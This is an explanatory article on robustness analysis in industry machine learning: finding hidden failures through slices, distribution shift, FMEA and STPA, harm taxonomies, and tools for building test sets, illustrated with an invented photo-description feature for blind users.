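# Robustness analysis in industry machine learning: foreseeing technical and social failures of deployed models

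## What robustness analysis is and who does it

Robustness analysis is the work of finding, measuring and helping to fix the ways a machine learning model fails in real use. It begins before a product ships and continues afterwards. Analysts look for failure modes, which are recurring ways a model or the product around it goes wrong, such as a face detector missing faces close to the lens. They try to find out how often each one happens, which users it affects and how much harm it does. Apple has a robustness analysis function, and people at other companies do similar work under titles such as responsible AI engineer or fairness tester.

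Suppose a phone has a feature that describes photos aloud to blind users. The feature and all its figures are invented, but it resembles products that blind people use every day and is simple enough to show where the difficulties are.

### Why a good average can hide failures

Engineers build such a feature by training a model on photos that each come with a description written by a person. The training procedure compares the model's output with the human description, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this many times across the whole collection. A model can do well on the photos it was trained on just by memorising them, so the engineers keep some photos out of training. The error rate on these held-out data is an estimate of how the model will do on new photos.

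The estimate holds only if the new photos come from the same source as the old ones. Engineers often get their held-out data by splitting one collection at random, so anything missing from the collection is missing from both parts. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with one simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the real world. The test images could not reveal the problem because they contained the same pattern.

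Averaging causes a separate problem, even when the held-out data contain the hard cases. Suppose the team tests the photo feature on 10,000 held-out photos, and human raters mark 600 of the descriptions wrong, an error rate of 6.0%. Someone then sorts the photos by lighting.

| Photos (invented figures) | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |
| Dim | 1,000 | 240 | 24% |
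| All | 10,000 | 600 | 6.0% |

The overall error rate is the average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of the photos: 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6.0%. The model fails on dim photos six times as often as on bright ones, but the overall rate is only two percentage points above the rate for bright photos, because nine photos in ten are bright. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) makes the same point, that the largest groups dominate accuracy over any full sample. The overall rate can even fall when the model gets worse on dim photos. If a new version cut errors in bright photos to 3% and raised them in dim photos to 30%, the overall rate would fall to 5.7%, and a team that watched only that number would ship the new version as an improvement.

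In medical imaging, this problem is called hidden stratification. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with a model whose high overall accuracy hides that it consistently misses one rare but aggressive type of cancer.

Real data show a pattern close to the invented example. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) had four AI models caption 1,859 photos of household products taken by blind and low-vision people, then checked all 7,436 captions by hand. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, identified the product correctly in 98.5% of the 729 photos with no quality problem, but in only 74.9% of the 1,130 with blur, bad framing, rotation or another fault. The pooled figure of about 84% hides this gap. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so these accuracy levels are out of date. A failure can also go unnoticed because a dataset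 contains too few examples of it. So few of these photos were too dark that the researchers left darkness out of their statistical analysis, and the dataset, though large, is almost no help in judging how the models perform in dim rooms.

### When use differs from the test

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a model and the data the model receives in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the large general-purpose models behind most current products, divides distribution shift into three kinds. Here, *x* stands for the input and *y* for the right answer.

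In covariate shift, the probability of meeting each kind of input, *p(x)*, changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The dim photos are a milder case of the same shift.

In label shift, the frequency of each answer, *p(y)*, changes, but the kind of input that goes with each answer does not. This happens to a model that diagnoses diseases from symptoms when one disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

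Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and answers, *p(y | x)*, so that the same input now has a different right answer. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States. A description of a photo that sounds natural in one region may use the wrong word for the same photo in another.

The kinds of shift matter in practice because teams have to detect them in different ways. A team that sees only the incoming photos can notice that they have become darker, but it can't detect concept shift that way. In the textbook's extreme example, every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight while the photos stay exactly the same, so only new labels from people would reveal the change. The same chapter also concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without any assumptions about how use will differ from training, so someone has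 to specify which changes to expect.

Getting this wrong can end a project before it has a product. The textbook describes a startup, once advised by its authors, that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but samples from healthy older men were hard to get, so it asked students on a university campus to donate blood. A model could have told the two sets of samples apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or exercise, without using any signs of the disease. The advisers thought the usual statistical corrections were unlikely to fix the data, and the money was wasted.

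Larger models still have this problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* says that today's biggest models generalise impressively but are still limited by their training data and make confident errors on rare or unfamiliar inputs.

### Slices, gaps and claims

A slice is a subset of the data defined by one or more properties, such as dim photos, or dim photos of medicine packets. Combinations of properties deserve separate attention. In the data from Garg and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was right on 78.3% of photos whose only fault was blur and 89.1% of photos whose only fault was rotation, but on 57.3% of photos with both. The last figure is rough because it comes from 75 photos.

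A subgroup gap is the difference in a performance measure between one group of people and another, or between one group and everyone. A slice need not match any social group, so the 20-point difference between bright and dim photos is not in itself a subgroup gap. It would lead to one if some users took more dim photos than others. That is likely here, because a person with no sight has little reason to switch on a lamp, while a person with some remaining vision does.

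Whether 24% is acceptable depends on what the company has promised, even if only internally. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain a stated behaviour, under specified conditions, to a stated standard. It gives the example of an image classifier that must hold a minimum accuracy when the test images carry random noise of a given severity. For the photo feature, a claim might be that descriptions are wrong for no more than 10% of photos below a certain brightness. The test result refutes that claim. If the claim had covered photos of any brightness, the same test would have supported it, with an error rate of 6.0%.

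Under this definition, evidence for one condition does not carry over to another, so a model that passes on dim photos may still fail on blurred ones. A robustness claim must also specify what it covers, because the model is only one part of a product. For example, the model may write a correct description that the speech software then cuts short, and a claim about the model alone would not cover that failure.

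In machine learning research, "robustness" often means defence against people who deliberately manipulate inputs to make a system misbehave. Analysis of this kind starts from a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. Owotogbe and colleagues call this adversarial robustness and distinguish it from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns changes that occur without anyone intending harm, such as noise, blur, poor light, worn sensors and unfamiliar data. Robustness analysis in industry is mainly about the non-adversarial kind. The two overlap, since analysts often attack their own models to find weak points, but they do so on behalf of ordinary users, such as someone using a phone in a dark kitchen.

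### The job at Apple and elsewhere

Apple's *AI Safety & Robustness Analysis Manager*, a job posting for a team lead, refers to "a dedicated Robustness Analysis function" and lists its duties. The analysts work with the people in charge of the model and the feature to choose axes of analysis, which are properties by which they break down performance, such as lighting, language, age or skin tone. Because the chosen axes will not cover everything, the team also develops tools and data to look for other biases and failure modes. It builds pipelines, partly automatic and partly human, that create test sets for the axes. It reports progress and problems in technical meetings and to the project's sponsors. When it finds a problem, it proposes mitigations, which are changes that reduce a failure or its harm, and leads experiments to test them. A companion posting, Apple's *Robustness Analysis &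 AI Safety ML Engineer*, adds the groundwork of testing the model on public datasets, describing the biases of the training set, and requesting new data collection.

For the photo feature, the analyst would choose light as an axis, assemble the dim photos, report the 24%, retrain the model with more dim photos and measure both slices again. Neither posting mentions authority to hold back a release, so on paper, at least, the analyst has influence through reports and experiments.

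Both postings already describe work on generative models, which produce new text or images instead of picking a label from a list as older models did, and Apple has since moved further in that direction. Apple's *Senior Machine Learning Software Engineer* describes a "Robustness and Safety AI" team whose work underlies Writing Tools, Image Playground and other Apple Intelligence features. In the company's 2026 postings, the old name appears mostly under desired experience. Apple asked for a background in "robustness analysis" in February, in *AIML - ML Engineer, Responsible AI*, and in "robustness testing" in August, in *AIML - Senior ML Engineer, Responsible AI and Safety*. The August role covers risk assessment, safety policy, mitigation and improvement after launch. A July posting, *AIML - Machine Learning Engineer, Red Teaming*, focuses on safety evaluations before and after shipping,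 using human graders and "auto-grading", in which a model scores the output. This focus on evaluation makes sense because a generated paragraph can be acceptable or offensive in many ways and can't simply be checked against a label like a classifier's answer, so someone must first decide what counts as a failure.

Other large companies advertise similar jobs under different titles. At Google, the *Engineering Analyst, Trust and Safety, RAI Novel Testing* (2026) designs tests for new AI products where no accepted method exists, and the *Analyst, Responsible AI Testing* runs structured safety, neutrality and fairness tests before launch. Google has also had "ProFair" (product fairness) analysts, who test products before launch and teach product teams to do the same. Microsoft AI's *Member of Technical Staff, LLM Evaluation* measures the Copilot assistant's performance and looks for failure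 modes and ways to reduce them. A Responsible AI group elsewhere in Microsoft identifies, measures, reduces and monitors risks in generated content. OpenAI has advertised for a data scientist in people research who would design test sets, run robustness tests and trace the causes of performance gaps between populations. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, finds the same trend across the industry, from improvised checks by individual advocates towards specialised roles and established procedures.

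### How practitioners at Apple go about it

An interview study from inside Apple is the closest evidence of what practitioners do, as opposed to what job postings ask for. For *ANGLER* (2023), a paper named after the software tool they went on to build, Robertson, Wang and colleagues interviewed 13 Apple practitioners for 30 to 45 minutes each. All had worked on models inside user-facing products or tools, from gesture recognition to recommendations. One, who worked on image captioning, had the title Robustness Analyst. The sample is small and comes from a single company, where the researchers also did the study, so it is better evidence of how practitioners reason than of how well their reasoning works in practice.

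They learned of suspected failures in three ways. Six of the 13 mentioned users, through reports or informal trials. One data scientist "just showed the app to other people" and discovered that an image classifier gave the same, often wrong, answer whenever a hand was in the picture. The held-out test had missed this because hands went with that answer in both the training data and the test data. The roadside detector's test had failed for the same kind of reason. User reports miss some failures because people rarely take the trouble to file them, and some cannot tell that anything is wrong, like a traveller who relies on a translation into a language they do not speak. This problem is acute for the photo feature, since its users cannot compare the description with the picture. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with an object recogniser in which blind and low-vision participants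 caught only half of its errors.

Practitioners also brainstormed with specialists. The practitioner who worked on gesture recognition knew which inputs would be hard for the model, and designers and accessibility experts knew which of those inputs real users would produce. The Robustness Analyst also looked for failures of other systems in academic research, the press and social media. Lists of possible failures go out of date quickly. One manager pointed out that slang changes, and words that were inoffensive last year may be offensive now.

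The remaining method was to compare users' inputs with the training data. Robertson and colleagues use "coverage" to mean how well the training data represent those inputs. Low coverage is a warning sign even before anyone has seen an error, and it can point to failures nobody had suspected. One practitioner described training on balanced classes and then finding that almost 90% of live traffic belonged to a single class.

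Any model makes scattered mistakes, so to learn whether a failure was systematic, the practitioners gathered more data of the same kind and ran the model on them. They called the result a stress test, a golden test set or an aggressor set; the paper's term is challenge set, a test set that targets one suspected failure. It can be hard to decide what counts as "the same kind". In one case the length of a man's beard seemed to affect the errors, but the annotations recorded only whether he had a beard. For the photo feature, a single bad description of a dim kitchen proves little, but a few hundred more photos from dim rooms would show whether low light causes the errors. The error rate on those photos would measure how well the model does in dim rooms, not how well it does overall.

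Once practitioners had found a systematic failure, they looked for its cause, usually by checking the challenge set against the training data for thin coverage or spurious correlations. They also judged how much the failure mattered. Some considered how many people it affected and how often, while others, including the Robustness Analyst, considered how bad the experience was for the user. One team asked its annotators to flag any mistake they found offensive or egregious. A manager of recommender systems wanted above all to shrink the group of users with poor experiences. These criteria can conflict because there is no common scale for comparing a rare but offensive error with a frequent but minor one. One data scientist said that setting priorities was "not just a pure data science question".

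Several practitioners first tried to fix failures with more training data, and one said the answer was "pretty much always" more representative data. Others also suggested better annotations, removing bad training examples, extra processing of the input, or new categories for the model to choose from. The Robustness Analyst mentioned changing the model's architecture or its loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Three people, including the Robustness Analyst, described ways to control the output directly, such as a block list of forbidden outputs or a table of fixed answers for certain inputs. A block list doesn't change the model, but a team can add one quickly, and practitioners might prefer the quick fix when an error was especially offensive or affected many users. One engineer had controlled the input by changing how people used the product. For the dim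 photos, the equivalent would be a spoken prompt to turn on a light, which the team could ship while it was still collecting photos to retrain the model.

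## Listing what could go wrong before testing

A team can build a challenge set only for a failure that someone already suspects. The practitioners at Apple identified some possible failures by brainstorming with specialists, but the results of brainstorming depend on who takes part. Safety engineers use more systematic methods to list what could go wrong in spacecraft and nuclear plants, and researchers have begun to try these methods on machine learning products.

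Models differ from most parts that safety engineers deal with because their mistakes cluster, as they did in the dim photos, and a second copy of a model would make the same ones. Steel axles break largely independently of one another, so engineers can estimate how often they will fail. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building products around models, advises assuming that any of a model's outputs may be wrong and designing the rest of the product so that a wrong output does little damage. A useful list therefore covers both the model's possible mistakes and what happens after them.

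### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) takes a product or process apart and goes through it one piece at a time. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out these steps:

1. List the functions of the product, or the steps of the process.
2. List the ways each one could go wrong.
3. Write down the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
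4. Write down the cause and score how likely it is to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Write down the controls, meaning the ways the team might detect the failure, and score detection from 1 (very likely to be caught) to 10 (very unlikely).
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

To fill in step 2, the analyst considers whether a function might fail completely, work only in part, do too much or do something unintended. One function of the photo feature is to read printed text aloud. It could read nothing, skip a line, read out a bank card in the background, or invent words.

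Here are two of the feature's failures with scores.

| Failure (invented scores) | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong name for a medicine | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Gives the wrong colour for a shirt | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |

The two failures have the same final number, but one could poison somebody and the other leads to a badly matched outfit. The scores are ranks, so a 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying them lets a low chance of occurring cancel out a terrible effect. If the medicine error scored 1 for occurrence instead of 2, its number would fall to 30 and the shirt would come first. The product is good enough for roughly sorting a long list, but a team should look at severity separately and deal with anything that could injure a user, whatever its number. The scores are guesses made before testing,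 so they can't replace a ranking of failures that the team has measured.

The detection score is easy to get wrong. In every example row that Rismani and colleagues give for the filter on users' prompts, the control is the product team monitoring user feedback. That control is weak for the photo feature because its users miss many of its errors. If the team learned of wrong medicine names only from complaints, a realistic detection score might be 8, which would make the number 160.

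### System-theoretic process analysis

Accidents can happen even when every part of a system does what its designers intended. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to find these. The analyst first lists the possible losses, meaning anything that users, staff or others value and could lose, such as a user's health. The analyst then works out which states of the system, called hazards, could lead to each loss. One hazard is the phone speaking the wrong name for a medicine with no sign of uncertainty.

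Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller, which can be a team, a person or a piece of software, sends control actions to whatever it controls and gets feedback in return. Suppose one team supplies the photo feature's model, and an accessibility team takes the control action of setting a confidence threshold below which the phone says it can't read the packet.

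For each control action, the analyst then considers what would happen if the controller failed to act, acted wrongly or acted at the wrong time. Suppose the model team ships a new version that gives higher confidence scores for all inputs, and the accessibility team adjusts the threshold a month later. For that month, the phone names medicines it should have declined to name. The late adjustment is an unsafe control action, even though neither the model nor the threshold is broken.

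Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Here, the cause might be that nobody tells the accessibility team about new versions. The fix is a safety requirement that the model team not ship a version until the accessibility team has checked the threshold. STPA produces no scores, so it does not show which requirement matters most.

### Both methods tried on an image generator

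In the 2023 study, Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written prompts, as professional artists might use it. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who had worked on such models, and read public documents. They then analyzed three stages with each method: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters in a product, and using that product to sketch a film for a client. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses.

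At the data stage, the FMEA covered six filtering steps, such as removing adult images and non-English text, and produced 22 failure modes. Ten were about performance; for example, filters that discard too much can leave too little data to train a good model. The other 12 had clear social or ethical implications. In one, a filter for foreign words might also remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The model would then never learn those words, making the product less useful to artists from those groups. As far as the researchers knew, this failure had received little public discussion.

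The STPA of the same stage happened to produce the same number of items, 22 unsafe control actions. Like the FMEA, it found the problem with new words, but it also found failures between teams. The responsible AI team might deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the filters. At the product stage, the product team might keep tuning the model without seeing results from the output filters, because nobody had set up that feedback. Testing the model would not reveal either problem. The FMEA had missed the late requirements because it covered what the filters do, not what teams tell each other. An analyst could add handovers between teams to an FMEA as process steps, but would have to think of doing so.

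The study shows that the methods can produce long, plausible lists of failures, but nobody checked whether those failures later happened. The researchers did the analyses themselves. None had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the developers they interviewed took no part in the analysis. No comparison group spent the same hours on ordinary brainstorming, so it is hard to know how much the methods' structure helped. The researchers stress that the methods revealed social risks without any modification, but a taxonomy of social harms also helped. They had presented it to the artists in the workshops, and the results of those workshops went into both analyses.

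It is unclear whether companies would use the methods. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) had earlier described both to 30 practitioners from six companies and collected their first reactions. The interviews suggested that the methods could give risk assessment a structure it lacked but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. Each stage takes only ten or twelve hours, but someone has to redo the analysis whenever the product changes significantly.

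### Kinds of social harm

An engineer can easily fill the effects column of an FMEA with only technical effects, such as "caption incorrect". A list of social harms reminds them to also record how the failure affects people. One such list is the taxonomy from the artists' workshops. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) compiled it from 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five main types.

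| Type of harm | What it covers | Invented example from the photo feature |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping, demeaning or erasing social groups | It describes a woman in a doctor's coat as a nurse |
| Allocative | Loss of opportunities or money, falling unevenly on different groups | It misreads the deadline on a disability benefit letter, and the user loses the payment |
| Quality-of-service | A product working worse for some groups than for others | Users with no sight get more wrong descriptions because they take more photos in the dark |
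| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people, or to someone's control, health or privacy | A controlling partner reads the saved descriptions to learn where the user has been |
| Societal | Damage to public knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | It describes faked news photos as real to many users at once |

The sub-types are often more useful than the headings. Under quality-of-service harm, Shelby and colleagues include the extra work people do to make a product function. They cite research in which speech recognition had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and describe how people change the way they talk to be understood. Similarly, a blind user might photograph a packet three times before getting a sensible answer. If the team scored only the last photo, it would miss the two failed attempts.

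A single failure can also belong to several types. If the feature wrongly guesses a stranger's gender from their appearance, it denies that person the chance to identify themselves, which is a representational harm. It may also distress them, which the taxonomy lists as an interpersonal harm. The taxonomy has no main heading for injury. It puts physical injury under "diminished health and well-being", which is also interpersonal, so the wrong medicine name falls under the same main heading as stalking.

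Shelby and colleagues warn that a taxonomy can narrow people's imagination and draw attention away from harms it leaves out. Their own taxonomy comes mainly from academic work with a Western outlook, and their literature review ended in July 2022, before most of today's generative products existed. A team would probably do better to brainstorm first and then use the taxonomy to look for harms it missed.

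### Tools that prompt people to imagine harms

Many people now build AI features by writing a prompt for a general-purpose language model, and they may never have heard of FMEA. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, interviewed ten such people at Google. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts. The researchers built a tool, also called Farsight, that works inside the program where people write prompts. It finds news reports of past AI incidents that resemble the prompt. A language model then suggests possible uses of the feature, the people each use might affect and the harms they might suffer. The user can edit these in a tree diagram.

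To test Farsight, Wang and colleagues recruited 42 people from one large technology company. Each participant listed possible harms of an email summariser without help, then worked on a different feature with one of three aids, then listed harms of an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen participants used Farsight, 14 used a simpler version of it, and 14 used a written guide that combined a Microsoft exercise with Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. On average, the Farsight group listed 2.4 more harms the second time, the group with the simpler version listed 3.0 more, and the group with the written guide listed practically the same number as before.

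The longer lists were no better by the study's measure. Raters with experience in responsible AI scored every harm for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not change significantly with any of the tools. Most participants at first began with technical faults, but after using Farsight, more of them began with who would use the feature and what for. One participant reported "thinking more about people who were actually using the product".

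The ratings are weak evidence in either direction, because the raters hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, three raters scored the severity of a wrong summary damaging a journalist's reputation as 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. Ratings this noisy could easily have hidden a real improvement in quality. The disagreement also casts doubt on FMEA's risk priority numbers, each of which is the product of three similar judgements.

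Participants made their second list right after using the tool, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts. Farsight also didn't help participants prevent the harms it raised, and one participant said this made them anxious.

AHA!, a tool from 2023, similarly uses language models to write examples of how an AI system's failures could harm particular groups of people. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers evaluated it by interviewing responsible AI researchers. Such interviews can show whether experts find the examples useful, but not whether the harms are likely to happen.

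Incident databases are a more realistic source of ideas, because most of what they record has happened to someone. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near misses, and a repository called AIAAIC also covers controversies. The problem is finding the few records that matter for a new product. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, built a tool that ranks 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC by their relevance to a product. It gives each incident a score between 0 and 1:

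score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share a given feature, such as the type of technology or the group of users, and 0 otherwise. The term *s* is the similarity of their written descriptions. Training sets the weights β and the constant *b*, and the function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Of the eight features, a shared type of technology raised the score most (weight 1.18), followed by a shared field of application (1.06).

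For a digital wallet, RiskLens suggested an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account details. The two products seem to have little in common, but a similar leak would be just as bad for a wallet. A simpler method that compared only the descriptions suggested a controversy about the images used to train Adobe's image generator.

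Tang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o compare the two methods' suggestions, and it chose those from RiskLens in 212 of 246 cases (86.2%). This is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had trained RiskLens's ranking on relevance scores from GPT-4o, so RiskLens had in effect learned to pick suggestions that GPT-4o scores highly. In a small human check, one of the researchers judged 50 pairs and a colleague verified the judgements, which matched GPT-4o's choices 86% of the time.

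The researchers also had 21 people with AI experience draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens and then revise the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the problem a second time. Perhaps more informatively, the participants pointed out that an old incident may not apply to a product that already has a safeguard against it, or to a country with different laws. An analyst can check for this without software by working out what allowed the old failure to happen and whether the new product shares those conditions.

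### How good is foresight?

None of these studies compared a list of imagined failures with the failures the product later had. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) came closer, though it used companies' public statements, not internal lists. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission have to disclose their material risks, meaning risks a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after. The researchers sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and looked for matches.

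In 852 cases (45%), a company had already disclosed that type of risk when the incident began. In another 99 (5%), a company disclosed it only afterwards, and in 950 (50%), none ever did. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand for 62% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 1% of social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Including later filings raises these figures to 67% and 2%. The share of incidents whose risk type was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

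The filings exist to inform investors, so they aren't enough to conclude that companies foresee breakdowns but miss social harm. A team may have foreseen a failure, tested for it and warned its managers, and the company could still leave it out of the filings as too small to affect the share price. Apple had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 12 of its 72 incidents. It employs people to look for such failures, so ignorance is unlikely to explain all of the other 60. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may not be material to a company of that size.

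Disclosure is not good evidence of foresight either. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a sentence about the company's AI in general. An annual report's warning that AI features may give inaccurate results could count as disclosing the risk of a wrong medicine name, even if the lawyer who wrote it had never heard of the photo feature.

The incidents are also a skewed sample. They come largely from press coverage, which favours big companies in the English-speaking world. More importantly, a failure that staff foresaw and prevented never becomes an incident, so the databases contain only failures that staff didn't foresee or didn't act on.

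Better evidence would have to come from inside companies. A team could date its list before launch and later record whether each confirmed failure was on it. If the photo feature had 40 distinct failures in its first year and 26 were on the list (invented figures), the team would have foreseen 65%. It should also count the failures it prevented and the listed ones that never occurred, because a team could score 100% by listing everything it could think of and then not have time to test most of it.

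## Choosing what to vary and building the test sets

To test for a failure on the list, a team has to decide what might cause it. Each suspected cause becomes an axis of analysis, and the team compares the model's results along it. For the photo feature, part of the list might look like this.

| Feared failure (invented examples) | Axis of analysis | Values to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong name for a medicine | Lighting | Bright, dim |
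| Skips a line of a letter | Device | Three phone models |
| Reads a German label as if it were English | Language of the text | Five languages |
| Calls a local dish by the wrong name | Region | Five regions |
| Needs several photos to get one right | User's sight | None, some |

There is never time to test every possible axis. The best reason to include one is that it could plausibly affect the result. *Designing Data* (Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues, 2023), a paper from MIT and Apple, gives the example of a person's accent, which matters for speech recognition but not for recommending wine. Axes that might affect the most severe failures, such as wrong medicine names, should come first.

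Some axes are much easier to record than others. The phone writes its model into the photo file, and software can estimate brightness from the pixels. Language and region are usually in the phone's settings, although someone whose phone is set to English may own a German packet. Personal characteristics are the hardest to record, because the team generally has to ask users about them. A team that tested only the axes it could record automatically might never notice that the product works worse for users with no sight.

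It often helps to record both a personal characteristic, to show who a failure affects, and the physical property behind the failure, to show what to fix. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, describe FHIBE, a Sony test set with both kinds of label. They found that face detectors did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he". For one detector, RetinaFace, the absence of visible hair was a significant factor, because men with no visible hair were often bald and the detector had trouble with bald heads.

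The team also has to set exact values for each axis before testing. For example, "dim" could mean below a specific average brightness. Owotogbe and colleagues list differences in the severity of the tested conditions as one reason robustness results are hard to compare.

### Four sources of test data

Photos that users have agreed to share are the closest to real use, but the team must pay to have them labeled, and they are sensitive. The researchers who used Apple's translation logs, which came only from users who had opted in, needed special permission and security measures. Logs also leave out people who tried the product and gave up. One practitioner told Hopkins and colleagues that people with problems were "invisible to the system because they didn't like using it". Heavy users, meanwhile, are overrepresented. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected chat histories from recruited users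 in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and the middle half of these users had between 15 and 193 conversations each. A random sample of conversations would mostly show the habits of the heaviest users, so a team might take the same number from each person.

Commissioned collection means paying people to supply data to a specification. It lets the team fill gaps deliberately, but it is expensive. For FHIBE, Sony paid outside vendors nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and kept 10,318, or about $30 per usable image. Quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about $450,000 more, and 25 staff worked on the project at least part-time at some point over two to three years. Photos without people can be far cheaper. Xiang and colleagues cite GeoDE, a dataset of objects that cost $1.08 per image, not counting the researchers' time. Paid participants also tend to supply tidier pictures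 than people take in everyday life. Someone paid to photograph a medicine packet, for example, will probably take more care than someone looking for a painkiller at night. People in FHIBE are mostly centred and close to the camera, which is probably one reason models scored better on it than on images from the web.

Public datasets cost little to obtain, but someone else chose what went into them. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 datasets of people. Most of the 27 came from the web, seven had been withdrawn by their creators, and only four mentioned consent. A model may also have been trained on the public data used to test it. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that accept text, images and sound. Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal identified the language of every clip from the public Common Voice collection but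 only 49.4% of clips from another dataset. Elobaid suspects that Phi-4 had been trained on Common Voice.

Generating synthetic inputs or altering real ones is the easiest way to get many examples of a rare condition. *Melange* (2026), for example, tests for social bias with 126,400 generated images, ten for each of 12,640 scenarios. Altering real photos also lets a team isolate the effect of a change. If the team darkens 500 bright photos, each pair has the same contents and the same right answer, so any difference in the results comes from the darkening. But photos taken in the dark also tend to have more blur, because the camera keeps its shutter open longer, and more noise from the sensor. The team could use darkened photos to find roughly where the errors begin, then collect a smaller number of real ones to check.

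### Rules, familiarity and the Angler tool

A challenge set can draw on any of these sources, but the right examples are hard to find among millions of unlabelled inputs. Robertson and colleagues built Angler, a tool for Apple's translation team, to find them in two ways.

One method uses rule-based unit tests, short programs that check whether an output obeys a simple rule. If an English sentence contains a web address, the translation should contain the same one. If the sentence contains 2015, that should not become 2051 in the Spanish. A translation of a clean sentence should not contain swear words. The tests don't require a correct translation to compare against, so they can run on users' requests as well as training data, and every sentence that breaks a rule goes into that rule's challenge set. For the photo feature, a rule might be that turning a photo sideways must not change the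 name of the medicine. Such rules catch only mistakes with a recognisable form, so they miss a fluent translation with the wrong meaning.

Angler's other method looks for subjects that users ask about but the training data barely cover. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns each training sentence into a list of 768 numbers, chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
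2. A program called UMAP reduces each list to two numbers, so that every sentence becomes a point on a flat map.
3. Angler estimates how densely the training sentences fill each part of the map. It places a small bell-shaped hill on every training point and averages their heights.
4. It places each user's sentence on the same map and looks up the density there. The logarithm of that density is the familiarity score.

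In symbols, for a user's sentence at point *u* and *n* training sentences at points *t*₁ to *t*ₙ:

familiarity(*u*) = log [ (1/*n*) × (*K*(*u* − *t*₁) + … + *K*(*u* − *t*ₙ)) ]

Here *K* is the height of a hill at a given distance and direction from its centre. A sentence gets a higher score when more training examples lie close to it. Angler then takes 50,000 of the least familiar user sentences, sorts them by topic and keeps the 100 largest topics as challenge sets. It adds nearby training sentences to each set, because the user sentences have no reference translations to score the model against.

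A set of sentences about health illustrates this. It includes "The fever burns you out", which a public English-to-Chinese model translated to mean that a fever burns you to death.

A low familiarity score doesn't prove that the model fails. A model may handle an unfamiliar topic well and fail on a familiar one. Robertson and colleagues did not check whether translations in the low-scoring areas were worse. They also point out that sentences with similar meanings are not necessarily equally hard to translate.

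Researchers watched seven people who work on translation at Apple use the tool for 45 minutes to an hour each. Three were engineers, and four worked in product management, design or analytics. The data were real English-to-Spanish requests and training sentences. The main task was to divide an imaginary budget of 2,000 sentences for professional translators to evaluate. Most participants would not commit to numbers, because there were too many sets to examine in the time and they often wanted to split the sets up or see more information first.

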